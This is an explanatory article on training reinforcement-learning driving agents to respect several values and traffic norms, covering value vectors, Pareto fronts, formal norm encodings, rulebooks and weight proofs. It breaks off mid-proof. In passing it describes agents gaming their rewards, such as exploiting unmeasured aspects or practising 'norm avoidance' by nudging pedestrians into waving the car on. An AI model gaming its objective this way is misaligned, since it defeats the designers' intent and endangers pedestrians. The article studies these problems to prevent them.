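# Training driving agents to respect several values and traffic norms at once

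## What it means to train a driving agent on several values

A driving agent is a computer program that chooses how a car moves. Researchers in value alignment, the study of how to make such programs act according to human values, want a driving agent to serve several aims at once: reaching the destination, protecting pedestrians and keeping passengers comfortable. These aims conflict in ordinary traffic. For example, a shorter, quicker route may run over a pedestrian crossing and a bumpy stretch of road, while a longer route that avoids both is safer and smoother. Whoever trains the agent has to express in numbers what each aim means and how much of one to give up for another.

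The training method is usually reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, such as where the car and the pedestrians are, and chooses an *action*, such as driving on or standing still. The surroundings then change, partly by chance, since a pedestrian may or may not step out. The agent receives a *reward*, a number that is positive for events the designer wants and negative for those the designer wants to avoid. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe the standard model for this, the Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the chosen action.

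The rewards from one trip add up to its return, and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events. The designer's intentions affect the agent only through these rewards. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that even a perfect learning algorithm is only as good as the measure it maximises.

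### Values, norms and value systems

A value is something worth promoting in driving, such as safety. A norm is a rule that requires or forbids conduct in a situation, such as giving way to a pedestrian at a crossing. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, model norms as conditions to fulfil and values as objectives to pursue. A driver either meets the norm of giving way or doesn't, but can achieve a value such as comfort to different degrees. According to Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, values are abstract goals that hold across situations, while norms usually concern specific actions. Safety, for example, matters both on a motorway and in a car park.

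Norms nonetheless serve values. In *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017), a norm supports a value when its purpose is to reach a goal in line with that value. Giving way, for example, supports safety but delays the car by a few seconds. Sileno and Zurek combine the two by using norms to limit the acceptable actions, from which the agent picks the one that scores best on its values. When a pedestrian is waiting, the norm rules out driving on, and the agent can then choose between braking early and braking late based on comfort. A known weakness of this approach is that the norms may exclude actions that the values favour. A flat ban on crossing a solid line, for instance, also bars a car from steering around a fallen cyclist. Sileno and Zurek therefore treat checking the norms against the values behind them as a separate, continuing task.

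A designer can treat the same concern as a value or a norm. A norm can become a reward, as in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), where the agent receives a fixed punishment if and only if its action violates the norms. A designer can also turn a value into something like a norm by setting a threshold, such as no more than two jolts per trip.

A value specification formally states what counts as promoting or harming each value, in a form a learning algorithm can use. For example, it might deduct twenty points when the car makes a pedestrian jump back and one point for each bump. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) call the meaning a value acquires in a particular setting its *grounding*. Two designers may agree that safety matters and still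 ground it differently, one by counting collisions and the other by measuring the distance the car keeps from people.

A value system consists of the moral values that members of a society share and their preferences among them (University of Barcelona, 2022). For a car, these preferences could be a ranking, such as safety before comfort and comfort before achievement, or a set of numerical weights. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, define a value system as a ranking, while Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use weights that sum to one. Unlike a ranking, weights specify how much of one value can be traded for another. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes human values as ordered by importance but says that the trade-off among competing values guides action, which is closer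 to weights than to a strict ranking.

### Why arriving counts as a value

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the label "achievement" for the agent's own task, getting to the shops. The term comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values common to all cultures: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz defines achievement as "personal success through demonstrating competence according to social standards". Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say diligence would also have been a natural choice, but they prefer achievement for its link to competence and personal success. Work by William Caballero, Roi Naveiro and David Rios on ethical and operational preferences in automated driving inspired the values in the driving example.

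Treating the task as a value, called achievement, lets a designer rank it alongside the others and state explicitly that arriving matters less than safety. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues insist that some value must always rank above achievement, because the end does not justify the means. Including achievement also helps in practice, because a car that never left its parking space would score perfectly on safety and comfort alone.

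Achievement may not be a *moral* value. Knoks and Slavkovik treat morality and self-interest as separate domains, each with its own standard, and they use the textbook picture of an agent pursuing its own goal as their model of self-interest. On that view, arriving promptly is a success for the agent but has no moral standing in itself. Schwartz's theory gives this doubt some support. It groups achievement with power as a form of self-enhancement and places it opposite benevolence and universalism, because seeking success for oneself is likely to get in the way of helping others. The objection hardly affects the mathematics, since renaming the component "progress" would leave the trained car unchanged. It matters more for how people describe the result, because the claim that a car "respects three moral values" is less impressive if one of the three is reaching its destination.

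### Four routes and their value vectors

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) keeps the values apart during training. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, build it from the parts of an ordinary Markov decision process: states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, the probabilities of each starting state, and a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. The one change is that each step earns a list of rewards, with one number per value. A policy π then has a value vector in place of a single score:

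V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Here E is the average over chance events, and each r is the list of rewards earned at one step. For the car, V(π) has three components: achievement, safety and comfort.

In an invented example of the vector, the car earns 12 achievement points for arriving, less one for every minute of driving. It loses 20 safety points if it forces a pedestrian to jump back, and one comfort point per bump. There is no discounting. The short route takes two minutes, carries a 30 per cent chance of an incident at the crossing and has four bumps, so its value vector is (12 − 2, −0.3 × 20, −4), or (10, −6, −4). A market street takes six minutes, with a 20 per cent chance of an incident and three bumps. The long clean route takes eight minutes. A cobbled lane avoids the crossing but takes nine minutes and has two bumps.

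| Route | Achievement | Safety | Comfort | Score with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −6 | −4 | 4.0 | −2.4 |
| Market street | 6 | −4 | −3 | 2.2 | −1.8 |
| Long clean route | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Cobbled lane | 3 | 0 | −2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. The long clean route dominates the cobbled lane because it is just as safe and also faster and smoother. None of the other routes dominates another. The short route, the market street and the long clean route therefore make up the *Pareto front*, the set of policies for which any gain on one value requires a loss on another.

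Choosing among the three requires deciding how much each value matters relative to the others. Linear weighting multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.6 for achievement and 0.2 each for safety and comfort, the short route scores highest. If safety gets the 0.6 instead, the long clean route scores highest.

The market street doesn't score best under either set of weights, and no positive weights would make it the best route. The average of the short and the long routes' vectors is (7, −3, −2), which is one point better than the market street on every value, so at least one of those two routes scores higher whatever the positive weights. In this literature, the *convex hull* is the set of policies that are best for some choice of linear weights, and here it contains only those two routes. A policy can therefore be a reasonable compromise and lie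 on the Pareto front, yet not be the best under any weighted sum.

How much that matters depends on whether the agent may act at random. A car that tossed a coin each morning to choose between the short and the long route would earn (7, −3, −2) on average and so dominate the market street. Hayes and colleagues note that randomly mixing the policies that linear weights can find is enough to construct the whole front. They also note that random choice is sometimes unacceptable, as patients would probably object to a random selection of medicines. Pedestrians might also object to a car that chooses its route at random.

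A lexicographic order needs no weights. It ranks policies by the most important value and uses each later value only to break ties. If safety comes first, comfort second and achievement third, the long clean route and the cobbled lane tie on safety, and the long clean route ranks higher because it is more comfortable. If achievement comes first, the short route ranks highest on that value alone, so its bumps and frightened pedestrians are not considered.

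Strict priority also has a drawback. Suppose the long clean route carried a risk of one incident in a thousand trips, which lowers its safety score to −0.02. The car would now take the slower, bumpier cobbled lane to avoid losing 0.02 points on safety. If it were also allowed to stay parked, it would stay parked, because parking matches the lane on safety and beats it on comfort. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) warn that strict priority can make learned driving policies favour a negligible gain in clearance over real progress, so that the car stands still. The problem is worse than the example suggests, because an agent works with noisy estimates of its value vector, in which exact ties hardly ever occur.

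### What one hand-tuned reward hides

Most designers of driving agents have used a single reward and tuned it by hand. They pick weights, train the agent, watch it drive and adjust the weights until the driving looks acceptable. Knox and colleagues asked research teams how they had designed their published reward functions, and all eight that described the process reported using some version of this trial and error.

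Tuning the weights can hide abrupt changes in the car's behaviour, as the four routes show. Suppose a designer gives achievement some weight and splits the rest equally between safety and comfort. The car takes the long clean route at every achievement weight from 0.2 to 0.45. Just past 5/11, about 0.455, it switches to the short route, and the chance of an incident jumps from zero to 30 per cent. A designer who had tried only 0.3 and 0.4 would not know about the jump. Hayes and colleagues call such tuning semi-blind for this reason. They also object that it leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that the people affected should decide, and that a single score does little to explain the car's choice afterwards. Scores of 4.0 and 2.4 show only which route scored higher, whereas the value vectors show that the car gained six points of achievement and lost six of safety and four of comfort.

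Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions by comparing two simple trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to the destination and one in which it stays parked. Nine of the ten papers they examined closely gave enough detail for the calculation, and seven of those nine reward functions scored the trip with the crash above staying parked. The team also calculated the crash rate above which each function would score driving below not driving. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as the team's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17, though one function came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. Presumably none of the designers considered crashes this acceptable. The scores were a by-product of weights they had chosen for other reasons.

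*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how a reward function can make crashing score better than waiting. Many designers penalise lack of progress at every step to keep the car moving. If an obstacle blocks the road for long enough, these penalties add up to more than the penalty for a collision. For example, if the car loses one point per second of waiting and fifty for a crash that ends the trip, crashing scores better once the wait would exceed fifty seconds.

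A reward vector would not by itself fix a badly chosen penalty, but it would keep collisions visible as a separate component. Some driving research now uses this approach. *EvaDrive* (2025) trains toward Pareto-optimal solutions, on the grounds that a single number masks the trade-offs between safety and efficiency. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses five components. The first covers basic driving competence and stays fixed, and the user's preferences govern the other four: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. However, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms for reward vectors are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and that most work considers two to four. Schwartz's full list would require ten.

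A single reward that is a weighted sum is enough if the people concerned know their preferences and those preferences are linear and stable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that, for any finite MOMDP, some set of positive weights preserves even a strict ranking. In the example, equal weights already preserve it, since they select the long clean route. The objection to hand-tuning is that someone fixes the weights before anyone has seen the behaviour they produce.

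### Three meanings of satisfying several values at once

A claim that an agent "satisfies safety, comfort and achievement together" can mean that it violates none of them. Each value then needs a threshold that the agent either meets or fails to meet. If the car must arrive without a single incident or bump, only the long clean route passes. If two bumps are tolerable, the cobbled lane also passes, although another route dominates it. If roadworks close both, no route passes. Average scores can obscure failures on individual trips. The short route's safety score of −6 stands for seven clean trips in ten and three in which somebody jumps back. A more direct measure is the joint pass rate, the share of test episodes in which the agent meets the criterion for every value. Separate pass rates do not determine it. An agent that passes each of three tests in 90 per cent of episodes may pass all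 three together in 70 to 90 per cent.

The claim can also mean that the agent follows the best policy under a ranking, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call an ethical policy. A finite set of routes always has a best one, so this standard is usable even when no route is clean, but meeting it doesn't guarantee safe driving. If the long clean route and the cobbled lane are closed, the best remaining choice with safety ranked first is the market street. An agent that takes it fully respects the ranking, even though a pedestrian has to jump back on one trip in five.

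It can also mean that the policy lies on the Pareto front, where no value can be improved without making another worse. Every winner under a strict ranking is on the front, because a policy that dominated it would also rank above it. But a policy can be on the front without winning the ranking. The short route has the worst safety and comfort scores of the four, yet it is on the front because nothing else is as fast. Being on the front therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum level of safety.

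### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematical proofs hold for every model that meets their assumptions, typically a finite set of states and rewards that are already specified. Other evidence is needed to judge whether a real street resembles such a model. Researchers can run an algorithm in a grid-world, a small map of cells, to confirm that it finds the policy the theory predicts and to measure how much computing time it needs. One example is the multi-valued car environment, in which a simulated car avoids pedestrians and bumps. Simulated societies have a narrower use. Researchers invent people with known values and test whether a program can recover those values from the people's choices. This leaves out the difficulty that real people may be inconsistent or disagree about what a value means.

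Driving simulators add sensors, steering and other traffic, so they can expose failures that don't appear in a grid, but only in the situations their builders included. Benchmarks score all systems with one formula so that they can be compared, but any formula that combines safety, progress and comfort includes a value judgement about how much each one counts. Studies of human judgement show what people think a car should do. Of these sources, only road records show what cars did among real pedestrians, but they come from particular cities and conditions, and a low collision rate does not show which values the designers trained a car on, or how.

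## Formal ways to write down pedestrian priority

People can follow the norm "give way to a pedestrian at a crossing" as a driving manual states it, but a learning algorithm needs a version it can compute. Researchers have written such norms in five main forms: a penalty in the reward, a filter on the allowed actions, a logical formula that a program checks over a whole drive, a ranked list of rules, and a set of reasons and exceptions that a separate module applies. The forms differ in what information the learner receives and in what counts as a breach.

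An invented example shows the differences. A car approaches a marked crossing at a constant 8 metres per second (about 29 kilometres per hour) while a person stands at the kerb, facing the road and waiting to cross. The car is 16 metres short of the crossing at step 0 and 8 metres short at step 1, one second later. At step 2 it is on the crossing, passing one metre in front of the person, and at step 3 it is 8 metres beyond. The person then crosses.

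### Avoiding a collision without giving way

The car hit nobody, but it did not give way. A measure that only counts collisions would give this drive full marks.

Finer measures capture part of the difference. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) scores driving programs against 19 formal rules, five of which concern pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Four of these apply to a person standing beside the road. The rules might, for example, require 1.5 metres of clearance and require a car about to pass close to someone to slow by at least 1 metre per second every second.

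| Rule | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | Touched nobody | Met |
| Enough time before a predicted collision | Its straight path missed the person | Met |
| Slow down when about to pass close by | Did not slow at all | Breached |
| Keep clear of people beside the road | Passed at 1 metre | Breached by 0.5 metres |

However, a car that slowed a little and passed two metres away would meet all four rules and still go first. None of the 19 rules requires the car to let the pedestrian go first. Giving way is about who uses a piece of road first, which distances and speeds capture only indirectly.

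### A penalty in the reward

An earlier paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022), gives the most detailed account of how a norm becomes a reward. It starts from the idea in moral philosophy that some actions, such as giving to charity, are good without being anyone's duty. A list of duties and prohibitions cannot express this, so the paper defines a moral value as a pair, ⟨N, E⟩. N is a finite set of norms, each of which prohibits, permits or obliges one action. E is a function that gives an action a score between −1, for strongly harming the value, and 1, for strongly promoting it. E must be consistent with N, so a prohibited action must have a negative score and an obligatory one a score of at least zero.

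For safety at a crossing, N could contain a single norm that prohibits driving across in front of a waiting pedestrian. E could give that action −1 and give 0.5 to stopping well back from the crossing. No norm requires stopping that far back, but it spares the pedestrian from wondering whether the car will stop.

Each part then becomes a reward. The normative reward, R_N, subtracts one point for every norm that an action breaks. The evaluative reward, R_E, pays out the score of praiseworthy actions and is zero for all others. The ethical reward for taking action a in state s is their sum:

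R_v(s, a) = R_N(s, a) + R_E(s, a), where R_E(s, a) = max(0, E(a))

The agent's task has a separate reward, which forms a reward vector with R_v. In the invented drive, R_v is −1 for the action that takes the car onto the crossing and zero otherwise. A car that stopped well back would receive 0.5. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises R_v breaks no norm and collects as much praise as possible, provided at least one policy can do both.

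The learner receives only the numbers, not the norm behind them, so small choices in the wording matter. If the designer writes the norm as an obligation to brake for a waiting pedestrian, the penalty applies at every step where the car could brake and doesn't. The same drive then loses two points, for steps 0 and 1. Because of the max in the formula, a blameworthy action can also carry no penalty. If E gives −0.6 to splashing a pedestrian but no norm prohibits it, the reward for splashing is zero. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose this to avoid restricting the agent further. Rewards for praiseworthy acts carry a different risk, because a car that could earn 0.5 at each stop might learn to circle the block and stop again.

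None of this tests whether the norm serves the value. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) propose such a test in *Value alignment*. They treat a norm as a change in the results of actions, as when a 20 per cent tax changes how much money a person has after payday. They then average how much each step improves or worsens things for the value, across all the paths possible under the norm. A designer could use this measure to compare a fine for not giving way with a lower speed limit before training anything.

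### A filter on the allowed actions

A filter removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, as in Sileno and Zurek's way of combining norms with values. In reinforcement learning, this is usually called *shielding*. The learner chooses from a shorter list of actions and may never experience a breach or its penalty, since a working filter prevents all breaches.

The filter has to act early because a car cannot stop instantly. At 8 metres per second, a car that brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop. In the invented drive, the filter must therefore intervene at step 0, since only 8 metres remain by step 1. Its guarantee depends on how accurately it models the car's brakes and whether it can recognise, from 16 metres away, that a person at the kerb is waiting to cross.

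Shields, which filter an agent's actions, suit prohibitions better than tasks. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery robot on a narrow bridge. A shield can enforce the duty not to push people into the river. The duty to rescue somebody who has fallen in requires a series of actions, so Dargasz trains a neural network for it. Giving way is mostly a prohibition, so a shield can handle most of it.

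### A formula checked over the whole drive

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to ordinary logic, so a formula can describe a sequence of events. A program records which basic statements are true at each step. This record, called the *trace*, either satisfies the formula or doesn't.

Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, used it to formalise part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 21.3, in their summary, tells drivers to stop if pedestrians are using a crossing or intend to. Their formula for a pedestrian p is:

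□ ¬ (on_crossing ∧ in_front_of_p)

In words, the car is never on a crossing and in front of the pedestrian at the same moment. Here is the formula applied to the invented drive:

| Step | On the crossing | In front of the pedestrian | Condition inside "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | True |
| 1 | No | No | True |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | False |
| 3 | No | No | True |

"Always" requires the condition to hold at every step, so the single failure at step 2 makes the whole drive count as a breach. The same trace satisfies a second formula, "always no contact with p". The two formulas distinguish giving way from not colliding more clearly than the distance measures do.

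The translation also replaces the Convention's test of what pedestrians intend with a test of where the car is relative to them, so someone who stands at the crossing facing the road while talking on the phone blocks the car just as a waiting pedestrian would. A different source text gives a different result for the same drive. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) formalises Rule 170 of the British Highway Code. As worded in the paper, the rule requires a car to give way to people who have *started* to cross. The person in the invented drive was still on the kerb, so the car complied with that formula. The formula also treats "give way" as a basic statement, so another program has to decide when it is true.

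Esterle and colleagues built a system in which a planner lists possible manoeuvres and a program discards those that break a rule. For a four-second plan in a scene with a pedestrian crossing, the planner listed 139 manoeuvres at one step per second, and 83 passed. At two steps per second it listed 75,441, many of them near-duplicates. Each took about 24 milliseconds to check, so checking them all would take about half an hour. The team expected that grouping duplicates would help.

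A designer can turn the result of the check into a penalty or a filter for a learning agent. A yes-or-no result gives the agent little guidance, because stopping a few centimetres over the line and racing across it both count as failures. Signal temporal logic, which Chang and colleagues use for most of their rules, adds real-valued times and quantities, so it can also measure how badly a drive breaks the rule.

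### A ranked list of rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at the self-driving company nuTonomy assume that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. They define a rule as a function that takes everything that happens in a drive, including what other road users do, and returns a violation score, where zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the seconds spent above the limit, and for harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with an order of priority.

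One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more, there is a higher-ranked rule it breaks less. Suppose the rules measure, from highest rank to lowest, harm to people, the seconds the car makes a pedestrian wait, and travel time. The invented drive scores (0, 2, 20), and a drive that stops scores (0, 0, 26). Stopping is worse on travel time but better on waiting, which ranks higher, so it is the better outcome. When every rule ranks above or below every other, as here, this method gives the lexicographic order.

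The designer of a rulebook may leave two rules unranked relative to each other. Neither outcome is then preferred in some pairs, and the manufacturer may choose either. Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook keeps all its strict preferences when a designer ranks two previously unranked rules, merges rules of equal rank, or adds a new rule at the bottom. This would let a country add local rules to a shared international list.

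Breaches are thus a matter of degree, and a planner receives the full list of scores for each possible trajectory. nuTonomy used the rulebooks for planning, not reinforcement learning. A learner could receive the scores as a reward vector, but noisy estimates would then cause the usual problems for strict priority.

### Norms with reasons and exceptions

In the first four forms, the designer decides in advance when the norm applies. In the fifth, a separate module determines this by reasoning about the situation. In Dargasz's proposed architecture, the module holds *default rules*, which link a morally relevant fact to an obligation unless something overrides it. One such rule could be "if a pedestrian is waiting, give way". When two obligations cannot both be met, a priority order between the rules determines which takes precedence. The module then activates a shield or a trained network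 to carry out the obligation.

The agent begins with few reasons and learns more from correction. If it drives past a waiting pedestrian because no rule covers the case, a *moral judge*, such as a group of people with a stake in the system, tells it which fact it should have acted on. The module then adds the missing rule. In the prototype, a program acted as the judge.

Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, uses formal argumentation instead. Here "the car must give way" is an argument, and other arguments can attack it. An argument stands if nothing successfully attacks it. Consider three:

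- A: a pedestrian is waiting, so the car must give way.
- B: the pedestrian has waved the car on, so A does not apply.
- C: the pedestrian has since stepped off the kerb, so the wave no longer counts.

With A alone, the car must give way. If B is also true, B defeats A and the car may go. If C is true as well, C defeats B, so A applies again and the car must give way. Alcaraz builds graphs of this kind for a ban on speeding and a ban on stopping on the road. The arguments come from advisers that represent different stakeholders. This idea is taken from an earlier system, Jiminy, whose stakeholders include the user, the police and the manufacturer. A reinforcement-learning agent learns to drive under the advisers' supervision.

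In both designs, passing in front of a waiting pedestrian is a breach only if the obligation to give way is in force at that moment. The module can also output the reason it was in force, which a penalty of −1 does not provide. Someone has to supply these reasons, and writing them by hand would limit the approach to small problems, so Alcaraz proposes an algorithm that extracts them from data.

### When stopping would cause a crash

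Now suppose a van is following so closely that it would hit the car if the car stopped for the pedestrian. The car can give way or avoid the rear-end crash, but not both. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write each value as a temporal-logic formula and call a situation a moral conflict when no plan satisfies every value, as here.

If braking in front of the van and driving across in front of the pedestrian each carry a one-point penalty, the two cancel out. The reward for arriving quickly then breaks the tie, so the car drives on only to save time. The proof by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that some policy breaks no norm. They set dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that where good arguments exist for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person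 would. That argument is persuasive when the options are evenly balanced, but here they may be far from even, since driving on might injure no one and delay the pedestrian by a few seconds, while braking might injure the van driver.

A filter that forbids both options leaves the agent with nothing to choose, so the designer must add a default, and that default decides the case. A checker with two strict formulas rejects every manoeuvre without ranking them. Grandi and colleagues consider dropping as few values as possible until some plan satisfies the rest, but here dropping either one is enough, so this doesn't settle which to drop. Counting dropped values doesn't help much either, because the count depends on how the designer divides up the rules. If there were also a separate rule against hard braking, stopping would break two rules and driving on only one. Grandi and colleagues solve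 this by putting the values in ranked groups.

Rulebooks do that from the start, so they can always compare the two options if the relevant rules are ordered. Choosing the order is harder. Censi and colleagues tested an unavoidable collision in which two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where the longer path allowed more time to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and hit a vehicle that was driving the wrong way. The same distinction decides the case of the van. The car drives on if avoiding any collision ranks above giving way, but it stops and is hit by the van if giving way ranks above avoiding collisions that others cause. Censi and colleagues think that priorities affecting safety and liability should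 be set by national or global regulation after public debate, not by engineers.

A reasoning module needs the same kind of priority between "a pedestrian is waiting" and "a van is close behind", but it can learn it from a judge's corrections instead of starting with it. However, whether a default rule applies does not depend on whether the chance of a crash is 5 per cent or 95. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and their probabilities in examining the framework. Priorities can also be crude. In the bridge example, a robot that ranks rescue above not pushing will push one person off the bridge to save another. Dargasz writes that this robot is arguably reasoning soundly, though many people would disagree.

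### When the pedestrian waves the car on

In the second test, nobody is behind the car. The pedestrian stands still at the kerb and waves the driver on, and a human driver would nod and go.

When a pedestrian waves the car on, a penalty that doesn't account for the wave still counts against the car for going. The car may go anyway, because the penalty for waiting can add up to more than this one, just as it can exceed the penalty for a crash. But the car would treat someone too frightened to step out in exactly the same way. A filter that doesn't account for the wave keeps the car waiting for as long as the person stands there, as does a rulebook that ranks giving way above travel time.

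All these forms can include the exception if the designer anticipates it. In temporal logic the formula becomes:

□ ¬ (on_crossing ∧ in_front_of_p ∧ ¬ waved_on_by_p)

Real laws have many such clauses. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates Virginia's traffic law into temporal logic, produces a similar formula for the duty to pull over for an emergency vehicle unless a police officer directs otherwise. It captured the necessary timing relations in 83.9 per cent of the sections evaluated. In the crossing formula, the exception applies to one pedestrian at a time, so a wave from one person does not release the car from its duty to another. Each further exception needs its own term in the formula and a detector that can recognise it on the street.

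In a rulebook, the exception has to go into the violation score itself, for instance by setting the score to zero after the pedestrian waves, because adding a separate rule above giving way is not one of the three safe changes. Chang and colleagues met a related difficulty in a scene where several pedestrians walked up close to the car. Their default ranking favoured swerving to keep the required distance, but most human judges preferred the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had approached the car. The ranking that fitted the judges' choices put predictable behaviour above extra clearance. The team suggests that rules should distinguish breaches the car causes from breaches others cause.

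Argumentation handles the wave most naturally, as in argument B above, and it also covers the pedestrian who waves and then steps out. But when a norm has exceptions, unlike a fixed ban, an agent may learn to get around it instead of following it, for example by bringing about the facts that switch it off. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance*. A car that creeps towards the kerb until nervous pedestrians wave it through would break no norm in force. Alcaraz proposes a way to reduce such behaviour in training.

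### Prices on violations and ambiguous rules

A common objection to penalties is that they let the agent break the norm whenever doing so gives a higher total reward. If stopping for the pedestrian takes six seconds and loses six points, and driving on loses one, the best policy is to drive on. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) add in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that combining several moral concerns into a single number can lead the agent to exploit whatever the number fails to measure.

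Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues multiply the ethical reward by a weight large enough that breaking a norm never increases the agent's total reward in the model. This answers the objection as long as some policy complies and the rewards match what the designer meant. A larger weight does not solve the second problem, because a car penalised only for collisions, however heavily, may still learn to pass a metre in front of people.

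Filters and formulas need no numerical penalty for a breach, but they depend on clear definitions. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as fuzzy and not well defined. A rule about waiting pedestrians, for example, must specify how close to the kerb a person has to stand and whether a glance at the traffic counts. Ghasemi and Crowley argue that rules fixed in advance are brittle when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change. Small differences in definition matter. When Chang and colleagues judged whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole body, the rulebook's ranking of two trajectories changed in 69 cases.

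Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll study the law closely and formalise it for one kind of road at a time, in their case dual carriageways. This approach can work, but it is slow. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against frightening farm animals.

Ghasemi and Crowley propose combining forms. A hard filter would first enforce the few non-negotiable limits. A second component would then choose, depending on the context, between a policy trained for good habits and one trained for good outcomes. At the crossing, the filter could rule out hitting anyone and leave the trained policies to handle waves, glances and tailgating vans. Ambiguity would then be a problem only for the filter's few rules. However, giving way would no longer be guaranteed, and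 a learned policy might again trade it for speed. They present the design as a conceptual framework and ask whether any such agent can ultimately avoid reducing its moral guidance to a single reward.

### Handing over control when values conflict

The car also need not resolve every conflict alone. Carmakers already define an *operational design domain*, the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which an automated car can drive safely. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a *value-aligned operational design domain*, which also specifies the value trade-offs the car may make by itself.

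Such a domain has two parts. The first is a ranking, possibly with gaps, of goals that the car may sacrifice according to their importance. The second is a set of conditions for entering the domain, staying in it and leaving it, each with a required level of confidence. The exit conditions also specify whether the driver, a remote operator or another system takes over. In the worked example, a car on a motorway may decide how to balance emissions, travel time and smooth traffic. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20 per cent longer. If the car predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.

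A handover takes time, so the car estimates the last moment at which an answer would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. This could work well for the pedestrian who waves, because the car is standing still and a passenger can look at the pedestrian and press a button. With the tailgating van, the car reaches the crossing two seconds after step 0, which is too soon for it to explain the conflict and for a person to decide, so a handover is nearly useless. The car would then carry out the fallback manoeuvre, which the designer would have chosen in advance by one of the five forms. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a plain-language account by the same team, opens with another case that is too fast for a handover, in which a dog runs into the road and the car has a fraction of a second to choose.

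Rakow and colleagues leave open what it means for a car to uphold a value that it may sometimes set aside. As a practical substitute, they suggest patterns that a monitor can check, such as putting environmental concerns ahead of driving efficiency for more than half the distance. For pedestrian priority, the equivalent would be a required share of crossings at which the car gives way. Such a target is easy to measure, but a car could meet it by giving way only where stopping barely delays its trip.

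## Proofs that fixed weights can enforce a ranking of values

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises a single number, while a ranking such as safety before comfort before achievement compares whole value vectors. To train a car on a ranking with such an algorithm, a designer needs weights that produce the same winner as the ranking does. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the search for these weights the *ethical embedding problem*. Given a MOMDP with rewards R₁ to Rₙ and a ranking of its values, the task is to find positive weights w₁ to wₙ such that every policy that is optimal for the single reward

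w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ

is also best under the ranking.

The requirement covers every optimal policy because a learning algorithm could return any of them, including any that put achievement before safety. The weights have to be positive so that no value drops out of training. They only need to ensure that the optimal policies follow the ranking, and may order the other policies differently.

### Why suitable weights exist

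Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that every finite MOMDP has such weights, whatever the ranking. The proof begins with two values. Suppose safety ranks above achievement, and fix the weight of achievement at 1. Let π be one of the safest policies and ρ any policy that is less safe. The safety weight w must be large enough that ρ loses more through lower safety than it gains through higher achievement:

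w > (A(ρ) − A(π)) / (S(π) − S(ρ))

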